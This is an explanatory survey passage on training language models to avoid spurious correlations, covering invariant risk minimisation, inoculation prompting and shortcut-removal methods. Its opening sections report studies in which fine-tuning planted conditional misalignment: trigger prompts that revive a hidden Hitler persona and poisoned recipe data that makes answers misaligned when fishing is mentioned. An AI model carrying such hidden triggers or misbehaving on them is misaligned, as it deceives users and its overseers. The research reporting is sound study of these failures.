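In the example with b = 5 and e = 80, the instruction raised the trait by 75 points before training. After training, it still raises the trait by 75 points, from 15 to 90. A model that shows the trait when asked may therefore just be following instructions, as it did before training. Evidence of a spurious feature has to come from prompts that did not raise the trait in the original model.

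In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers when it received harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking. These instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the fine-tuning on insecure code must have created the link.

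Another dataset gave the model a hidden persona. It combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to questions that requested that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies without the instruction, but in close to 100% with it. Some models also adopted the persona when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction.

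These results varied a lot. With the instruction to be funny, the rate was 0% in some models and 90% in others. A different training instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The experiments therefore show that a behaviour can attach to the superficial form of a prompt, but not how often this happens.

A model can learn to link a behaviour to a subject in the same way, without any added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

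The source of the training responses also matters. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned from false answers to trivia questions that either it or another model had written. When later given the exact training instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on the other model's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the instruction or one with the opposite meaning. However, Qwen3-32B did not benefit substantially from training on its own responses.

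Studies from later in 2026 examine what makes a prompt act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activations under different prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to those under the training instruction, the more strongly it brought the behaviour back. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly invented token in the training instructions. Negating the instruction often still produced the unwanted behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

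If only the bad examples come with an added instruction, the presence of any instruction predicts bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) weakens this correlation by adding prompts to the clean examples too. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and some negate the instruction used with the bad examples. This encourages the model to respond to what the instruction means, because having a prompt no longer distinguishes the bad examples from the clean ones.

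## Training and querying language models for invariance

Text comes from identifiable sources, such as encyclopedias, news sites and film subtitles. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such sources as environments. Its method continues training an existing language model.

### A shared body with several output layers

The method adapts IRM Games, the version of IRM with one classifier per environment. The main body of a language model turns text into features, so it serves as the representation Φ. The output layer turns the features into a score for every word in the vocabulary, so it serves as the classifier w. Peyrard and colleagues give the model one output layer per environment and average the scores:

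ŷ = softmax((1/n) · Σ wₑ(Φ(x)))

Here n is the number of environments, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The environments take turns:

1. Draw a batch of text from one environment and hide some of its words.
2. Run the batch through the shared body and all n output layers, and average their scores.
3. Compute the ordinary loss for predicting the hidden words.
4. Update the shared body and that environment's own output layer, leaving the other layers unchanged.
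5. Repeat with the next environment.

If the word "doctor" predicts "he" in one source and "she" in another, the two output layers push the averaged scores in opposite directions. If a word supports the same prediction in both sources, the layers push in the same direction and the model learns to use that word. The loss has no penalty term, so there is no penalty weight to tune, and the extra computation is negligible.

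A fixed-length training run may stop before the game reaches its equilibrium, where IRM's condition holds. The main experiments measure the quality and bias of the predictions rather than how far the model is from that equilibrium.

In the simplest experiment, one environment held the plain text of Wikipedia articles and the other held full web pages with their HTML code. The experiment measured perplexity on plain text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Ordinary training (ERM) on both environments lowered DistilBERT's perplexity from 14.43 to 4.71, and invariant training lowered it to 4.43. The gain over ERM was small but consistent across training settings.

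### Removing a gender correlation

The next experiment tested whether the method could remove one known correlation. Peyrard and colleagues divided a collection of Wikipedia text into two environments and swapped all the gendered words in one of them, so that "he" became "she". After training, they hid the gendered word in test sentences and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the female word (s_f) and the male word (s_m). Their measure of bias is

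B = 1 − H(s_f / (s_f + s_m))

where H is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two options. B is 0 if both words are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one. A split of 85% to 15% gives 0.39, which was also DistilBERT's average before the extra training.

When the two environments were about the same size, ERM and invariant training reduced the bias equally well. ERM needed equal sizes because it learns the average across all the text. If "doctor" goes with "he" 80% of the time in the original text, it does so 20% of the time in the swapped text. A model trained with ERM on equal amounts of both learns a rate of 50%, but with ten times as much original text it learns about 75%. With a swapped environment a tenth the size of the original, invariant training reduced the bias as much as ERM did with equal sizes, and its general perplexity was no worse.

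Swapping the words preserves legitimate correlations. In "___ is the best doctor, she is great!", the later pronoun determines the missing word, and the two agree in both environments.

This success may come from balanced sampling rather than invariance. The method draws a batch from each environment in turn, so the small environment supplies as many batches as the large one, which by itself would balance the original and swapped text. Koh and colleagues attributed IRM's only win on WILDS to a similar side effect of sampling. Training ERM on equal numbers of batches from each environment would distinguish the two explanations. Two partial versions of the method, one without averaging and one without the alternating updates, did better than ERM but worse than the full method, which suggests that the separate output layers also contribute.

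The results were weaker with natural environments. The Pile collects 20 kinds of text, such as news, subtitles and scientific papers. The researchers trained on 11 of them and tested on the other 9. DistilBERT's perplexity on the unseen kinds was 31.52 with ERM and 30.32 with invariant training. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose only from 72.12 to 72.45.

Perplexity on new text of the familiar kinds improved much more, from 26.02 to 20.25. This is odd because IRM usually loses accuracy on familiar data. Averaging the output layers without alternating updates lowered perplexity to 22.31, so most of the gain probably came from the averaging. Peyrard and colleagues conclude that the Pile's divisions aren't the best environments for the GLUE tasks, and they leave the choice of environments to future work. They also warn that much larger models may behave differently.

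### Changing the data, the updates or the query

Most of the recent methods work on larger models, and they intervene at different points. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) rewrites the fine-tuning examples, and *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) and *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) change the training updates. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) changes only how the trained model is queried.

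| Method | Model size (weights) | Test | Baseline | Result | Does it impose invariance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Ji | 3 billion | Logic questions that defy common sense | 70.8% | 82.5% | Yes, by removing event names |
| Matton and colleagues | 1.5 to 12 billion | Grading mathematics despite misleading opinions (AUC) | 0.08 | 0.68 | Yes, for a named shortcut |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Four reasoning benchmarks, unfamiliar data | 63.8% | 77.0% | Partly, by damping conflicting updates |
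| Cao and colleagues | 3.2 million | Artificial tasks with a misleading shortcut | 19.4% | 87.9% | No |
| Tian and colleagues | 7 billion | General reasoning after training on mathematics | 51.4% | 66.2% | No, IRM is only an interpretation |

The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, which for Tian and colleagues means fine-tuning on correct solutions only.

Gui and Ji replace the events in a question with random capital letters, so a question about husbands who set an alarm becomes a question about A and B. Another language model rewrites the questions for both training and testing. If the rewriting is accurate, the answer can't depend on the event names, because the fine-tuned model never receives them. The method doesn't compare environments, and the paper cites IRM only as background. With 100 training examples, the method helped on questions that defy common sense but lowered accuracy from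 99.5% to 87.5% on ordinary ones, where common sense had been a useful shortcut.

Matton and colleagues keep the shortcut in the text but cancel its effect. A second program edits the input to produce one version for each value s of the shortcut, and the method averages the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σ wₛ · M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the edited text, M(xₛ) is the model's prediction for it, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a biography describes an attorney when the text is edited to describe a man, and 30% when it is edited to describe a woman. With equal weights, the final prediction is 55% whether the original biography describes a man or a woman. Matton and colleagues prove that such a predictor is invariant to the shortcut if the weights depend only on the relevant content and the edits change only the shortcut.

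Averaging a model's predictions with equal weights over versions of a text that differ only in the shortcut ranks examples correctly under the method's assumptions but distorts the confidence. A two-valued shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time in training shifts the model's log-odds by about 2.9 in one direction or the other. If a text's relevant content justifies a probability of 90%, the model predicts 99% for one version and 32% for the other, and the average is 66%.

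In one task, models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct after reading a user's opinion of it. Without fine-tuning, they had an average AUC of 0.11 when the opinions were mostly misleading, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Averaging over the possible opinions raised it to 0.61. The models had stopped following the user but were still poor at grading, so invariance to a shortcut doesn't guarantee a good answer. Averaging also requires someone to know the shortcut and list its values, which IRM doesn't require.

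### Comparing gradients

Cheng and colleagues come closer to IRM because they compare environments that differ in subject. A large model rewrites each reasoning problem as a problem in mathematics, medicine, law and science with the same logical structure. The smaller model then trains on worked solutions to all four. For each weight d, the method computes the variance V of the four gradients and multiplies their average by

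exp(−τ · V)

with τ = 0.5. If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is zero and the update stays at 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.14.

This condition is weaker than IRM's. The factor is never zero, so the damped update for a weight is zero only where the plain average is zero. Damping can lead training to a different solution, but it doesn't rule out solutions that depend on the subject.

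The varied data contributed more than the damping. On three benchmarks, training on a single subject scored 12.6 points below the full method on average, while training on all four subjects with plain averaging scored 4.1 points below it. Plain averaging also beat every competing method on those benchmarks, including IRM. Across all four benchmarks, IRM averaged 66.7%, about three points above ERM.

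Cao and colleagues compare each training example with a trusted set. In one of their tasks, a tiny network decides whether a + b is at least 10, but 70% of the training labels follow the simpler rule of whether a is at least 5. The method gives an example less weight if its gradient points away from the gradient on 500 validation examples, or if most of its gradient comes from the answer rather than the reasoning. It also removes parts of these examples' gradients.

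All 500 validation examples follow the true rule, so the method receives information that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. When the shortcut was misleading, IRM scored 34.4% and the new method scored 87.9%, but IRM didn't have that information. A more informative comparison would be with a model trained directly on the 500 examples, much as Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced set.

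### Wrong answers as environments

Developers usually discard reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but Tian and colleagues used it for fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B did as well on mathematics when fine-tuned on wrong solutions to mathematics problems as when fine-tuned on correct ones, and almost 15 points better on general reasoning. That gap was about 10 to 15 points in all five models, which had between 3 and 32 billion weights. When the training data came from a general-knowledge test instead, wrong solutions improved mathematics scores by only about two points on average.

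They suggest that different kinds of error act as environments, so that the model learns reasoning that is stable across them. The training doesn't enforce this, because it uses the ordinary loss, and a later version only gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly. The environments would also be very uneven, because one category, "Evaluation System", covers 71% of the wrong mathematics solutions. A more ordinary explanation of the gain may be that wrong solutions come from harder problems.

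### Adapting to the environment

IRM discards a feature whose relation to the target varies across environments. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, propose that the model instead infer which environment it is in and use the feature accordingly. Their method, in-context risk minimisation, supplies unlabelled examples from the environment as context for each prediction. Language models adapt to their prompts in a similar way.

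Unlabelled examples can reveal how reliable a shortcut is. In the two countries from the first section, shape is right 85% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. If shape and colour err independently, they agree on 71% of pictures in the first country and 78% in the second. A model that has learned that higher agreement means colour is more reliable could measure the agreement without labels, then follow shape in the first country and colour in the second. It would be right 85% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, whereas a model that uses only shape is right 85% of the time in both.

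Telling 71% from 78% with few mistakes would take roughly 600 pictures. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) reports the same tendency on a small artificial dataset, where more similar environments required more examples to tell apart. Context can help only if a single input doesn't already reveal the environment.

Gupta and colleagues report significant improvements in out-of-distribution accuracy and found that training with context produces better features. But a model has to extrapolate when it adapts to a very different environment. If colour were right only 10% of the time, it would agree with shape on 22% of pictures. The best response would then be to reverse the colour rule, which a model can't learn to do from the two training countries.

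Adaptation is also the wrong goal for factual questions, because their answers should stay the same when the context changes. In the example from the previous section, 30% of informal pages gave the boiling point of water as 90 °C. A model that adapted perfectly to informal text would reproduce that error.

### Asking under several framings

Lopez-Paz turns that requirement into a procedure in *Against All Likelihood*, published in November 2026. It treats the context of a question as its environment and needs no change to the training:

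1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to the question.
2. Ask the question again under each of these framings, and collect the answers with their reasoning.
3. Ask the model what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
4. If they have nothing in common, decline to answer.

A developer could also fine-tune the model on the resulting answers. The framings for a patient's symptoms might be the perspectives of three medical specialists. Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments.

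The procedure differs from majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most common one. Voting removes random variation but strengthens the effect of a bias in the prompt. If a prompt leads the model to a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, and otherwise to the right one, the majority is wrong 84% of the time with five samples and 98% with twenty-five. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, voting over five samples raised accuracy on misleading examples only from 19.4% to 23.3%. Changing the framing can expose such a bias if some of the framings don't share it.

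Agreement between framings is not evidence of truth if they all draw on the same mistake. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of France may repeat it when asked to answer as a doctor, a lawyer or a historian. IRM guards against useless invariant predictors by also requiring a low loss on labelled data, but this procedure has no labels. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's framings aren't independent sources, and that finding shared errors requires other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments. Fine-tuning on the shared answer could entrench the error.

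If there are too many framings, the answers may share only content that is true but uninformative. A bias can survive when the framings are too few or resemble each other. The model also chooses the framings and judges what the answers share, so whatever it tends to overlook affects both steps.

Lopez-Paz expects the approach to succeed where IRM struggled because a language model can write out its reasoning. The label "waterbird" doesn't reveal whether a classifier used the bird or the water, but a language model exposes the shortcut if it writes that it sees water behind a bird it can't identify. He notes that this advantage depends on the written reasoning being faithful. A model could rely on the water and still write a plausible account of the bird's beak, and comparing explanations would then fail to reveal the shortcut.

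Of these experiments, the one by Matton and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea, since it also varies the context of a question. But it varies one known shortcut and averages the predictions, so it provides no evidence that a model can find the right framings itself.

### The scaling objection

All of these methods may be unnecessary if the training data are varied enough. A shortcut lowers the training loss only while it predicts well on average. With enough sources, the correlation will fail in some of them, and ordinary training then pushes the model away from using the shortcut, even if nobody has identified it or labelled the sources. Gui and Ji describe the causal version of this argument, in which learning from sufficiently random data approximates learning from a randomised experiment.

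There is good evidence that varied training data can reduce the need for IRM. On DomainBed, ERM learned to classify Colored MNIST digits by shape once the training data included the environment with reversed colours. Varied data also accounted for most of the gain in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A language model with a long context can often identify the source of a text, so it can use a relation only where it holds. IRM's own guarantees require many different environments, and once a developer has collected them, ERM may work too.

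However, a correlation has to break often enough to affect the average. Suppose a background rule is right 95% of the time in most sources and 10% of the time in a few unusual ones, while a shape rule is right 85% of the time everywhere. The unusual sources must supply about 12% of the pictures before the shape rule has the lower error on the pooled data. In the gender experiment, ERM remained biased when the swapped text was scarce, even though that text consistently contradicted the correlation.

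In Gui and Ji's results, how well ordinary fine-tuning worked depended heavily on the kind of variety in the training data. Fine-tuning on 90% of CLadder, a set of causal questions with many combinations of events, reached 95.7% on questions that defy common sense, slightly better than their own method. On PrOntoQA, the set of logic questions in the table, the same amount of training reached 74%, against 93% for their method. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still had the problem despite broad pretraining. Its accuracy on PrOntoQA was 85% on ordinary questions and 67% on those that defied common sense, although writing out its reasoning narrowed the gap to about six points.

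Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution. This is a good reason to doubt that any dataset can be complete, but a weaker argument for IRM, because IRM can't detect a shortcut that held in every training source.

The reply is stronger if the model keeps learning after deployment. Lopez-Paz suggests using invariance to decide which new data to learn from, with unrelated groups of users as the environments. Periods of time would be a poor choice of environment because real but new patterns would look unstable. For example, the name of a newly elected president would fail a test of invariance over time but pass one across groups of users.
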